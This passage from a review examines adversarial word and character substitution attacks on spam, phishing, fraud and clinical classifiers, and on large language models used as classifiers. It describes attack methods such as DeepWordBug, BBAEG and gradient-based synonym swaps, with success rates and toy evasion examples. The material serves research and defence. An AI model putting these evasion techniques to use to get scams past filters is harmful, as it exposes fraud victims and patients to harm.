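Adversarial training is the easiest defence to add to an existing BERT classifier, but the developer needs to check that the classifier still responds to words such as "not". Interval bounds are hard to justify for single-word changes because testing every listed synonym directly gives the same guarantee without reducing accuracy. A detector makes most sense where people already review uncertain cases and can handle the extra alarms.

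An operator could also put a detector in front of an adversarially trained classifier. On news stories, SP-Attack succeeds 33.7% of the time against SP-Defense, and RTD-Guard misses 2.5% of TextFooler's alterations. Multiplying these rates suggests that fewer than 1% of attacks would get past both. Neither group tested the two assumptions behind this estimate, which are that the detector catches one changed word as reliably as several, and that changes that still fool the classifier after adversarial training are no harder to detect than the rest.

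## Fraud screening

Researchers developed most of the attacks above on film reviews and news stories. Fraud screening is harder to attack because the altered text must still defraud someone, and a bank or mail provider checks more than the wording. Some screens classify messages, while others classify written statements or lists of card payments that contain no sentences. The best evidence concerns messages, though few of the experiments limit the attacker to changing one word.

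### Spam filters

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) trained six neural spam filters and attacked them with altered words, letters and sentences. Their main results come from the Enron collection of 33,716 emails, about half of them spam. Five of the filters looked up whole words in a vocabulary built from the training emails, while the sixth, DistilBERT, splits unfamiliar words into pieces.

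To choose which words to alter, they submitted each word on its own to one of the filters, an LSTM, and recorded the spam probability. This takes one query per vocabulary word, and the attacker can reuse the list on every email, much like the good words of 2005. They selected 3% of the collection's words this way, altered them and tested all six filters. The table shows each filter's accuracy.

| Filter | Unaltered | Synonyms | Words deleted | Words replaced by an unknown-word marker | Random letters inserted |
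|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 96.3% | 65.4% | 55.4% | 64.4% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 97.4% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 79.9% |
| Fully connected network | 98.4% | 96.8% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 79.4% |
| Convolutional network | 98.9% | 97.1% | 77.6% | 88.8% | 77.1% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 96.6% | 85.7% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 93.8% | 81.3% | 55.4% | 63.7% |

Replacing words with synonyms had little effect, but this is weak evidence that spam filters resist such changes. Many of the selected words had no synonym, so the attack left them unchanged. It also made its changes in one pass, whereas TextFooler and its successors check whether a substitution has fooled the classifier and try another synonym if it hasn't.

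A spammer can't put an unknown-word marker into an email, but a misspelling can have a similar effect. For the five filters with whole-word vocabularies, inserting letters lowered accuracy to within one percentage point of the level reached by deleting the words, probably because the filters ignored the misspelled words. Inserting letters lowered DistilBERT's accuracy much more than deletion did. DistilBERT still processes the fragments of a misspelled word, and these seem to have caused additional errors.

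An accuracy of 55% is poor, because a filter that let everything through would be right about half the time on equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail. Of the LSTM's 3,009 errors under the unknown-word attack, 3,006 were of the same kind. Hotoğlu and colleagues explain them as spam classified as legitimate mail, but their tables list them as false positives, which normally means legitimate mail classified as spam. If the explanation is right, the filter missed 93% of the spam.

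They acknowledge that the attack may change too many words to be practical, and that it is hard to verify whether an altered email is still spam. The closest result to a single-word attack is in a 2021 study they summarise, in which Gu and others significantly reduced the accuracy of a naive Bayes filter by adding just one well-chosen word to phone messages.

Hotoğlu and colleagues also added a whole legitimate sentence to each spam email. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 7.2 points for five of the filters. In their table, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 59%, but they describe all the filters as highly resilient to this attack, so that figure may be a mistake.

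### Phishing filters and automated search

In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (October 2025), Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues trained five conventional phishing classifiers on 120,000 emails, representing each email by the average of its word embeddings. They then ran an automated search for changes to about 500 more recent phishing emails that would fool the classifiers, using three ready-made recipes from TextAttack and one of their own.

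All four recipes misspell words. TextBugger normally swaps words too, but Kulal and colleagues removed that part. The study therefore shows what a search can do with misspellings, but not with synonyms.

The DeepWordBug recipe ranks the words by importance and misspells them in that order until the label changes. The Pruthi recipe imitates typing errors, changing at most one character per word and only a limited number of words. It tries the possible errors throughout the text before choosing one, so it needs many more queries than DeepWordBug. The table shows average results for three of the classifiers on texts averaging 31 words.

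| Classifier | DeepWordBug: success rate | Words changed | Queries | Pruthi: success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96.6% | about 9 | 76 | 8.0% | about 2 | 1,425 |
| Small neural network | 69.1% | about 8 | 100 | 6.1% | about 2 | 1,404 |
| Nearest neighbours | 21.4% | about 3 | 137 | 14.7% | about 2 | 1,414 |

Two typing errors were enough to get between 6% and 15% of the phishing emails past these classifiers. The much higher rates for DeepWordBug came from misspelling up to a third of the words, as in "acc0unt l0cked react1vated". Most people could still understand such an email, but many would be suspicious if it claimed to come from a bank.

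Kulal and colleagues also trained versions of the classifiers that correct spelling and split words that have been run together. They saved the emails that DeepWordBug had got past these versions, corrected the spelling and classified them again. Logistic regression caught 94% of them and the neural network 89%. For the versions without spelling correction, the equivalent figures were 16% and 18%.

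This overstates the protection, because the attack searched without the spelling corrector and so did not look for misspellings that the corrector misses or turns into a different word. Spelling correction also does not undo a correctly spelled replacement, such as "cable" for "wire".

Spelling correction also changed the neural network's results on ordinary mail. On emails from later years, the network caught 93% of phishing with correction, up from 90% without it, but the share of its alarms that were real fell from 83% to 77%.

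The passage of time did more harm than spelling correction did. Without correction, the neural network missed 1.2% of phishing emails from the same years as its training data, but 9.9% of those from later years, even though nobody had altered them to fool it. A bank that tests its filter only on old messages may therefore overlook a larger problem than adversarial wording.

Hotoğlu and colleagues saw something similar when they had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. DistilBERT classified 71% correctly, while the other five filters managed only 32% to 46%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers didn't give GPT-3.5 access to the filters or use it to search for their weak spots. The filters had been trained on much older emails, and the new ones were probably too different.

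### Why preset changes did so little

Hummel and colleagues tried preset edits on their phone-message classifier, and none got spam past it. This doesn't contradict the phishing results, because an automated search keeps the edits that lower the score and continues until the label changes or it runs out of edits to try.

Suppose the toy fraud filter treats a misspelled word as if it were deleted. A tester whose preset list changed only "transfer" in "urgent wire transfer" would see the filter still stop the message and would conclude that it handles misspellings. A search would find within three attempts that misspelling "urgent" gets the message through.

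Character substitutions made one of Hummel and colleagues' spam messages easier to catch, raising DistilBERT's spam probability from near 0 to nearly 1. Odd spelling can itself be a sign of spam, as random dictionary words were for the filters of 2005. When Hummel and colleagues normalised the text before classifying it, the probability fell back to nearly 0. Normalising a message can therefore remove evidence of fraud as well as undo an attack.

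A classifier's design also affects how well it handles altered words. In *Every Character Counts*, Chiper and Ionescu (2025) built phishing filters that process an email one character at a time. When they altered up to 10% of the characters in phishing emails using DeepWordBug's methods, the accuracy of their best filter fell only from 97.7% to 96.0%. After training on altered emails, it classified 98.6% correctly. If someone writes "acc0unt", a filter with a whole-word vocabulary no longer recognizes "account", but a character-level filter can still use six of the seven letters.

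That advantage doesn't extend to word swaps. A character-level filter can still learn that "wire" is a stronger sign of fraud than "bank", so replacing "wire" with "bank" could fool it. Chiper and Ionescu tested no word swaps, but they describe a 2023 study in which Gholampour and Verma ran TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and DeepWordBug against phishing filters. Even BERT and two related models misclassified more than 70% of emails in some cases. Kulal and colleagues describe another attack that replaced words in spam with harmless synonyms and lowered the detection accuracy of neural filters by over 15%.

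These results suggest that synonyms had little effect on the six spam filters more because they were chosen without a search than because spam or phishing text is especially resistant. But the 70% figure needs the same caution as other attack success rates, since BAE could change a phishing email so that it no longer asks for a password.

### A language model as a phishing filter

Chiper and Ionescu also tested Llama 3.2, a Meta language model with 3.2 billion parameters, by having it label 1,000 altered emails as phishing or legitimate. It labeled 76.8% correctly, compared with 94.9% for their own filter, which has about 50,000 parameters. On a laptop without a graphics processor, Llama took 7.6 seconds per email and the filter took 0.009.

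The comparison doesn't show that the altered characters fooled Llama. Chiper and Ionescu report no result for Llama on the 1,000 original emails, so it may have been just as inaccurate on those. Running that test would have shown how much of the error came from the attack. They had also trained their own filter on emails altered in the same way.

### Written statements and financial posts

An insurer or investigator may want to know whether a written account is true. Someone giving a false account can have a language model rewrite all of it instead of changing a single word. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested this in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, using 243 true and 262 invented stories about events in people's lives.

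They asked GPT-4-turbo, another OpenAI model, to rewrite the invented stories to seem truthful at about the same length. In one version, they also told it that liars avoid details others can check, and asked it to add only details that nobody could check. The model added a secluded setting, lush forests and a lake shimmering in the moonlight to a plain sentence about renting a log cabin in Italy.

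Some human judges rated how truthful each story was. Others rated only how detailed it was, which earlier research had found to be a better way of spotting lies. The machine classifiers were a fine-tuned language model and a simpler model based on short word sequences. In a second experiment, Kleinberg and colleagues aimed the rewriting at either human readers or a machine.

Rewriting the stories worked when it was aimed at the kind of judge being tested, human or machine. Machine accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing, when the rewriting was aimed at machines, but stayed between 63% and 78% when it was aimed at people. The gap between human ratings of true and invented stories almost disappeared when the rewriting was aimed at people, at −0.07 and −0.04 standard deviations. When it was aimed at machines, people who rated the level of detail could still distinguish the stories to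 some extent, with gaps of 0.30 and 0.36.

A dishonest claimant would therefore benefit from knowing whether a person or a program will assess the statement, and an insurer that uses both would be harder to fool. But the experiment used personal stories, and nobody was claiming money. An insurance claim also comes with dates, receipts and repair bills that the insurer can check. The experiment's results are about judging honesty from wording alone, not about single-word changes.

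In *A Word is Worth a Thousand Dollars* (2022), Xie and colleagues attacked models that use tweets to predict whether share prices will rise or fall. The attacker can't edit other people's tweets, but can quote one with a word replaced, so that the model receives the altered copy along with the original. In a trading simulation, these altered quotes caused an additional 32% loss to the portfolio.

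This attack is market manipulation, and it targeted a trading model rather than a fraud screen. It still shows that an attacker may be able to influence a classifier by adding to the text it collects, without access to the original. The loss also depends on the simulated trading strategy. A fund that combined tweets with prices and company accounts, or limited the size of each trade, might lose much less.

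### Card payments as sequences

Banks also screen lists of payments, where each record includes an amount and a code for the type of merchant, such as a supermarket or petrol station. A neural network can give each merchant code an embedding and process a customer's payments in order, much as BERT processes words. Fursov and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) that adding a couple of generated payments could fool such a model.

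Adding low-risk payments can keep a fraud screen from flagging a card. Suppose a screen gives each payment a risk value and flags a card if the average exceeds 0.28. Ten payments with a total risk of 3.0 average 0.30, so the screen flags the card. Two small supermarket purchases with a risk of 0.1 each bring the total to 3.2 and the average to 0.27, so the screen no longer flags the card, even though it still has all the suspicious payments.

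The search methods for text carry over fairly easily. An attacker can try different merchant codes and see which lowers the score most, or use their own model's gradients to estimate the effect, as HotFlip does with words. Fursov and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know the bank's model.

The rules for a valid change are different for payments than for text. A fraudster can reword an email before sending it, but can't change payments that the bank has already recorded. Fursov and colleagues therefore paid special attention to payments added at the end of the sequence. The attacker also has to choose an amount for each added payment. Neighbouring payments are less closely related than neighbouring words, so an odd one stands out less.

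A stolen card is still stolen after someone buys a coffee with it, so adding payments doesn't raise the dispute about meaning that changing words does. But each added payment costs money and takes time, and the bank screens it too. Fursov and colleagues studied transaction models in general, so we can't tell from their result how often the method would get a stolen card past a working fraud screen.

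### What a fraudster can try in practice

The experiments on spam and phishing used public emails and classifiers the researchers had trained themselves. The attacker could usually see a score after every query. A fraudster who sends test messages to their own account at a mail provider learns only whether each one reaches the inbox. Sending a hundred versions of the same scam also gives the provider a reason to block the sender. Similarly, Hotoğlu and colleagues consider methods that query the filter for every word impractical for attackers who have limited access and want to avoid detection.

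These limits matter more for some kinds of fraud than for others. DeepWordBug needed about 100 queries per phishing email, which is very little for a fraudster who sends the same text to a million people. A fraudster who writes a different email for each victim has to repeat the search every time, but a single successful email can be worth the effort. The FBI recorded 21,489 complaints of business email compromise in 2023, according to figures that Hotoğlu and colleagues cite. In this kind of fraud, the sender typically poses as a colleague or supplier. Losses came to $2.9 billion, or about $135,000 per complaint.

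A fraudster can also test changes on another classifier without alerting the target. Hotoğlu and colleagues used their LSTM to make a word list that worked against all five of their other filters. As with the universal triggers, however, all the classifiers were trained on the same data.

An altered message must still work as a fraud, so the attacker has to leave the link in a phishing email unchanged, or the supplier's name and the fraudster's account number in a false invoice. A better measure than the usual success rate would count only messages that pass the filter and that people would still act on.

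The text is only one of the signals available for fraud screening. Hotoğlu and colleagues removed links and numbers before classification, and Kulal and colleagues removed numbers and replaced each web address with a general term. A mail provider, however, can check where a link leads and whether the sender's address is genuine. A bank can check whether the customer has paid this account before, the amount is unusual or the payment comes from a new device.

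Suppose the toy fraud filter adds 0.5 to the score when a payment goes to a new account. "Urgent wire transfer" now scores 1.2 and "urgent bank transfer" scores 0.4, so the filter stops both, even though the swap still lowers the score by 0.8. The extra signal will also stop some legitimate payments to new accounts, so the bank can't give it too much weight.

These other signals are weaker in some of the most expensive frauds. An email from a colleague's hacked account comes from a genuine address, and a customer tricked into paying uses their usual device and password. The bank must then rely more on the wording, the amount and the account receiving the money, so a word swap that fools the text classifier is more likely to let the fraud through.

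## Clinical text

Medical writing has more exact synonyms than film reviews or news stories do. *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts* (2025) notes that a doctor may record hypertension as "high blood pressure", "elevated blood pressure", "htn" or "hbp". A patient who takes ibuprofen may call it Advil. A classifier should give the same result whichever synonym is used. But some terms that look interchangeable lead to different care. An adenoma is one kind of polyp and usually needs closer follow-up than a harmless kind, so replacing "adenoma" with "polyp" removes clinically important information.

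General similarity scores are a poor check on such swaps. They often accept opposites, so a score would probably accept "hypotension" for "hypertension", which reverses the diagnosis. It might also reject "htn", an abbreviation for hypertension that is rare outside medicine.

Researchers can instead look up medical synonyms. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, includes a thesaurus of 3.2 million English medical concepts, each with the phrases that express it. The same library's RxNorm links brand names of drugs to generic names, and its MeSH vocabulary covers diseases and other subjects. The DrugBank database also lists synonyms for drugs. These resources are far more precise than WordNet, but they don't show which name suits a given sentence. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026)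 describes an attempt to add abbreviations to notes by find-and-replace. Some abbreviations had meanings too complex for this method, so a language model had to do the replacement.

Clinical notes contain many terms that can be replaced. In *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 expanded an average of 15.8 abbreviations per note and replaced 3.1 non-standard terms. A detailed review of 20 notes found no loss of clinical content. But replacing "feeling blue" with "symptoms of depression" arguably added clinical content, because the new phrase suggests a diagnosis. A classifier that looks for depression could reasonably score the two phrases differently.

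### The opioid example and the billing motive

The best-known word swap in medicine comes from an illustration in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019). A hypothetical algorithm rates a patient's risk of opioid abuse as high when a note contains "back pain" and "chronic alcohol abuse", but as low when those terms are replaced with "lumbago" and "chronic alcohol dependence". According to the caption, the figure demonstrates how such attacks might work. Finlayson and colleagues had run experiments only on three classifiers of medical images, not on clinical text. The illustration changes two terms, so it isn't a single-word perturbation.

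In a news report on the work, Metz and Smith (2019) gave the same word pairs directly after describing the image results and wrote that these pairs could change an AI "diagnosis". A reader could easily think the researchers had tested this.

Only one of the two pairs consists of true synonyms. "Lumbago" is a medical name for low back pain, but alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence have separate billing codes, and doctors have traditionally regarded dependence as the more serious condition. A change in a risk model's score may therefore be justified when "alcohol dependence" replaces "alcohol abuse", although the score should go up, not down.

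There is better evidence of a motive. American insurers process billions of medical claims a year and increasingly use machine learning to detect fraud. Finlayson and colleagues put medical fraud at $250 billion and describe "upcoding", billing for a more expensive service than the one performed, as rampant. Other practices fall short of fraud and involve no false statements. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay, and to bill instead for its component diseases, such as hypertension. If insurers also used classifiers to read notes, a doctor convinced that a patient needed an opioid could learn which phrases get the prescription approved.

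However, in these examples people chose billing codes from experience, and no program searched for wording by querying a classifier. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. An attacker might also leave the note unchanged. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes attacks, tested on 1,200 patient notes, that altered a model's hidden instructions or its training so that it would, for example, recommend unnecessary scans.

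As a defence, Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each record when it is first made, so that investigators can tell whether someone changed it later. This would reveal a billing department's edits to finished notes, but not a doctor's choice to write "lumbago" in the first place. Finlayson also told Metz and Smith that changes made to satisfy an insurer's AI could stay on a patient's permanent record and affect later decisions.

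### An attack that uses medical synonyms

Mondal (2021), in *BBAEG*, built an attack for biomedical text. Older attacks replace one word at a time, so they can't swap a whole name such as "colorectal adenoma" for its synonym. BBAEG works as follows:

1. Find the names of drugs and diseases in the text and look up their synonyms in DrugBank or MeSH.
2. Rank the words by deleting each in turn, as TextFooler does.
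3. Starting with the most important word, try the listed synonyms if it belongs to a medical name. Otherwise, try BERT's top ten suggestions, keeping those with the same part of speech and a similarity score of at least 0.75.
4. If no replacement changes the label, misspell the word by moving two of its letters or adding symbols to it. If that fails too, write out any number in words.

The target classifiers decide whether a text mentions an adverse drug event, meaning harm caused by a medicine. Mondal tested them on tweets and on the ADE corpus, a standard collection of sentences. The table shows accuracy on the ADE corpus. SciBERT, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT are versions of BERT trained on scientific, biomedical and clinical text.

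| Classifier | Before | After TextFooler | After BAE | After BBAEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85% | 59% | 60% | 54% |
| RoBERTa | 86% | 75% | 74% | 70% |
| SciBERT | 88% | 53% | 56% | 50% |
| BioBERT | 87% | 51% | 48% | 45% |
| ClinicalBERT | 81% | 54% | 58% | 50% |

These figures correspond to attack success rates of about 19% to 48% for BBAEG. On the tweets, its success rates against the same five classifiers were about 30% to 57%. BioBERT and SciBERT, which have specialised training, were slightly more accurate than BERT before the attack but less accurate after it. Mondal suggests that they are more sensitive to small changes because their training already covered the vocabulary.

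BBAEG beats the better of the two older attacks, TextFooler and BAE, by only three to five percentage points, and part of that lead may come from misspellings, which the older attacks don't use. When Mondal tested the kinds of change separately on two classifiers, moving letters lowered accuracy by an average of 38 points and replacing words lowered it by 35. BBAEG usually changes more than one word. On the ADE corpus it altered between 7% and 23% of the words, or roughly one to five in a 20-word sentence.

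Two biomedical experts checked 100 altered texts from each attack on each collection. For BBAEG, the labels were correct for 90% of the ADE sentences and 94% of the tweets, compared with 78% and 85% for TextFooler. Most of BBAEG's successes against BERT therefore seem to be real errors. Multiplying its 36% success rate on the ADE corpus by 90% gives about 33%. The paper also mentions 50 annotations for each sample, which seems inconsistent with using two experts, so it isn't clear how many judgements these figures are based on.

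The experts also found BBAEG's texts the most natural, with average scores of 4.56 and 4.23 out of 5. In one sentence, BAE had replaced the drug "clozapine" with "hydrochloride", which isn't the name of a drug, and "pulmonary eosinophilia" with "pulmonary disease". BBAEG used "clozapinum" and "Loeffler Syndrome" instead. But "clozapinum" is the Latin name, which few doctors would write in an English note, and Loeffler syndrome is only one form of pulmonary eosinophilia. In another sentence, BBAEG changed "schizophrenia" to "dementia praecox", a term that psychiatrists abandoned long ago. Medical thesauruses include old, foreign and narrower terms because they help people search the literature. A hospital testing how its classifier handles its own staff's wording would need to remove most of these terms first.

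Neither collection contains hospital notes. Raja and Tuwani (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, attacked a system that reads discharge summaries and assigns the 50 most common diagnosis codes. They used gradients to choose typing errors that looked accidental. Changing fewer than 3% of the words significantly reduced the system's performance, though they call the results preliminary. In a 1,500-word summary, 3% is 45 words, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of changing a single word.

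### Brand names and generic names

The clearest evidence on exact synonyms comes from Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*. They replaced generic drug names in multiple-choice medical questions with brand names for the same drugs, which left the correct answers unchanged, and compared language models' answers before and after.

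Matching brand names to generic names took much more work than looking them up in RxNorm, which gave 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names. Gallifant and colleagues removed brands that are also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform", and made a first set of replacements. Two doctors then found many errors. Some brands were creams, which made no sense in a question about an intravenous drug. Others were veterinary products or combined several drugs. Names like insulin and caffeine also caused problems because they can refer to substances in the body or in food. After further filtering with language models, a doctor picked one brand for each of 525 generic drugs, and both doctors removed the remaining questions that the swap had made ambiguous.

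That left 378 questions from the MedQA collection and 348 from the MedMCQA collection, averaging about two replacements per question. The table gives combined accuracy for six of the 23 models.

| Model | Generic names | Brand names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6% | 69.7% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 70.9% | 64.6% |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% |
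| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% |

Accuracy fell by about four percentage points on average, though two models did better with brand names. Some of the figures for commercial models look doubtful. GPT-3.5 scored 97%, well above the newer and generally stronger GPT-4o, and Gallifant and colleagues don't explain why.

A four-point drop is small compared with the success rates of adversarial attacks, but nobody searched for the most damaging name. A doctor chose one brand name for each drug without looking at the models' answers, so the result is closer to what would happen if patients or doctors used different names.

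### Why the drug's name matters

Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the drop occurred because the models had partly memorised the exam questions, which mostly use generic names. To check, they searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for eight-word sequences from the questions, and found overlaps for 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones. Ignorance of brand names doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the larger models matched brand names to generic drugs correctly more than 97% of the time when asked directly.

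But this evidence fits the explanation poorly. If changing a name stops a model from recalling a memorised answer, accuracy should fall most on the collection with the most overlap, yet it generally fell more on MedMCQA. Perhaps a model that has seen a question many times still recognises it with one name changed. The test on OLMo, a model trained only on Dolma, is inconclusive. Its accuracy didn't fall on MedQA and fell by three points on MedMCQA, but it had originally answered only 31% of the MedQA questions correctly. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so its accuracy had little room to fall and showed little sign of memorised answers.

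Brand names are also much rarer than generic names in training text. In the Dolma corpus, the median generic name appears 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. A model may correctly identify Inderal as propranolol when asked, yet fail to use everything it has learned about propranolol when a question mentions only Inderal.

Later research points to another possible cause. Many generic names have an ending that shows the drug's class, such as "-olol" for beta blockers or "-pril" for a group of blood-pressure drugs. In *What's in a Name?* (2026), models often accepted invented drugs with such endings as real and described their properties. Even "tablecillin" could pass as a plausible drug. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports on a study of Olmo 3, a more recent model from the same institute as OLMo. The model showed little sign of specific knowledge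 about 51% to 59% of the drugs tested, and for another 12% to 18% it seemed to rely on parts of the name. Brand names usually lack these endings, so replacing a generic name with a brand name usually removes the clue. Repeating the brand-name test separately for drugs with and without such endings would show how much of the drop this explains.

Attackers can also search for drug and disease names that mislead a model. Xian et al. (2024), in *Assessing Biomedical Knowledge Robustness in Large Language Models by Query-Efficient Sampling Attacks*, searched for medical terms to use as misleading wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. They found that swapping in these terms could also distort a common method of showing which words influenced a model's answer. A doctor who checks that explanation before trusting an answer could therefore be misled by both.

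### Sorting medical papers by study design

Gallifant and colleagues tested mostly general language models. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) tests a specialised classifier that labels research papers by type, such as randomised trial or case report. People who compile evidence reviews use these labels to find relevant studies, so a wrong label can make them miss a paper.

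Ming and colleagues used software to find the names of diseases, drugs, genes, places and parts of the body in each paper, and replaced them with other entries from the UMLS. A synonym substitution changed "colorectal cancer" to "large intestine cancer". A concept substitution changed it to an advanced bladder cancer, which alters the paper's medical topic but not its study design, such as case-control.

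The most severe test replaced every such name with a different concept and also deleted, inserted or moved words at random. F1, which reflects both wrong and missed labels, fell from 0.668 to 0.573. The classifier missed 25.4% of the labels it had previously assigned correctly. Synonyms did less damage than different concepts.

This 25.4% isn't comparable with the success rates of single-word attacks because it comes from changing every medical name in a text, without searching for the worst replacement. Ming and colleagues say that the random edits leave the correct label unchanged, but deleting "randomised" from an abstract could remove the main evidence for that label. Some of the lost labels may therefore be reasonable responses to a damaged text.

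They tried two remedies. Masking replaces the medical names in half of the training texts with general markers such as "drug" or "disorder", which makes the classifier more likely to use other words. Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts the paper's topic from the first one's internal embedding, and trains the first to make that prediction harder. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, it doesn't need altered texts.

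| Training | F1, original texts | F1, altered texts | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% |

Masking recovered 0.028 of the 0.095 lost, or about 30%, without reducing performance on the original texts. Domain-adversarial training recovered almost nothing by itself. For randomised trials in people, masking nearly halved the loss in F1, from 0.192 to 0.101.

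Masking every training text instead of half lowered F1 on both original and altered texts, because the topic sometimes helps to identify the design. The classifier trained with both methods stopped recognising one randomised trial in pigs as veterinary, apparently because it had learned to give less weight to words about animals. Ming and colleagues tested only one underlying model, so other classifiers may respond differently.

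### Ordinary differences between clinicians

Doctors describe the same patient in different words even when they aren't trying to fool a classifier. *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* compared notes that psychiatrists and internists wrote on identical cases of depression and schizophrenia. When the researchers grouped the notes by how much editing it would take to turn one into another, the two specialties formed separate clusters, as did notes written by language models. A classifier trained on psychiatrists' notes may therefore be given unfamiliar wording when a hospital uses it on another ward or introduces software that drafts notes.

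Some small differences in wording do change the meaning of a clinical note, however. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes doctors changing "due to" to "likely due to" and adding "obvious" to "no retinal or optic nerve disease". Each edit adds one word and makes a diagnosis less certain, so a classifier that separates confirmed from suspected disease should be sensitive to such edits.

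Wording can also convey a judgement of the patient. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that stigmatising language in notes skews language models' decisions. One of its test notes describes a man with sickle cell disease in severe pain as "narcotic dependent" and "insisting" on his pain score. A doctor could record the same symptoms without casting doubt on them. Stigmatising wording can lead to a worse recommendation even when nobody is attacking the system. But the note contains many loaded phrases, so the result doesn't show the effect of any single one.

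Other tests found smaller or mixed effects. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested health-related texts after adding typing errors, replacing words with others that sound alike, or removing words. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 results. These results come from only 72 tests, because most tests measured the same answers in several ways. The changes were heavy, affecting at least 10% of the words or characters. BlueBERT, a medical version of BERT, was fairly robust when classifying medical abstracts, with 28 of its 36 results falling by less than 5%.

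*BioPulse-QA* (2026) tests how well language models answer biomedical questions. Paraphrasing lowered F1 in four of 12 comparisons and raised it in seven, with changes ranging from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), language models rewrote whole clinical notes, and varying the style instructions made little difference to predictions made from the rewritten notes. Adding rewritten notes to the training data improved prediction of diagnosis codes from human-written notes, especially for rare codes.

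Averages like these can hide changes for individual patients. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 notes correctly, one note per patient. If rewording the notes makes it wrong on 50 of those and right on 50 others, accuracy is still 80%, but 100 patients have a different label.

*Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis*, a study of software that reads colonoscopy and pathology reports, tested typing errors but not synonyms, arguing that synonym replacement is rare in practice and that "adenoma" has no exact equivalent. Skipping synonyms is reasonable for reports with a small, fixed vocabulary, but not for general notes that contain fifteen abbreviations each.

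The evidence gives more reason to worry about ordinary variation in wording than about deliberate manipulation. In Gallifant and colleagues' study, doctors chose common brand names without trying to fool the models, and most models still lost accuracy. The effect was modest, though, and the test used exam questions, not patients' records. Deliberate attacks do more damage in experiments, and the billing system gives people a reason to try them, but none of these studies documents an attack on a working clinical system. The studies also don't measure how often replacing one term with an exact synonym changes the label of a real hospital note. A hospital could measure this by replacing one term at a time in its own notes with names its staff use, having a clinician confirm that each swap preserves the meaning, and then counting the labels that change.

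## Large language models as classifiers and as writers of attacks, 2023 to 2026

An operator could replace a small trained classifier with a large language model and a prompt such as "Is this message fraud or harmless?" The published tests suggest that a larger model helps somewhat, but size alone doesn't remove the vulnerability to single-word changes. Large models have processed far more text than BERT, which may help them treat "urgent wire transfer" and "urgent bank transfer" alike.

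### How a language model gives a label

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or word piece) that could come next. An operator who can see these probabilities can classify a message by comparing those of the possible labels. In an invented example, after "urgent wire transfer" the word "fraud" has a probability of 0.50 and "harmless" 0.25, with the rest spread over other words. Fraud's share of the two is 0.67. If replacing "wire" with "bank" changes the probabilities to 0.36 and 0.39, the share drops to 0.48, below a threshold of 0.5 for flagging the message. A language model used this way therefore still has a threshold that a one-word change can move a message across.

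Many commercial models return only the generated text, so the operator gets a label without a score. With an open model, the operator can also add a classification head, a final layer like BERT's that gives one score per label, and train it on labelled examples.

Changing one word in the prompt can affect how the model classifies every message, whereas a swap in a message affects only that message. The nearest equivalent to the prompt in the toy fraud filter is the bias of −2.0. Lowering it to −2.8 would let through every message that had scored less than 0.8 above the threshold, including "urgent wire transfer". Outsiders normally can't edit the prompt, so the main risk is that a developer rewords it without retesting the classifier.

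*PromptRobust* (2023) simulates plausible user errors in prompts. It pairs each text with 84 altered prompts, which gives about 567,000 combinations across 13 datasets. At least 85% of the people in its human study found the altered prompts acceptable. This check matters because rewording a prompt can change the question. For example, a model told to look for "suspicious" messages instead of "fraudulent" ones should flag more messages.

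### Larger models under word swaps

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three families of open models, T5, OPT and Llama, on five classification tasks and attacked them by replacing words with synonyms. T5, from Google, has separate parts for reading and writing text. OPT and Llama, from Meta, are decoder-only models, which use a single network to predict the next token, as most chatbots do.

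The attack is white-box. It uses gradients to find an influential word, collects replacements with similar embeddings, and picks the one that moves the text's embedding furthest in the direction that raises the loss. It then repeats these steps. In the examples Yang and colleagues print, the attack changes the text but not the prompt. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

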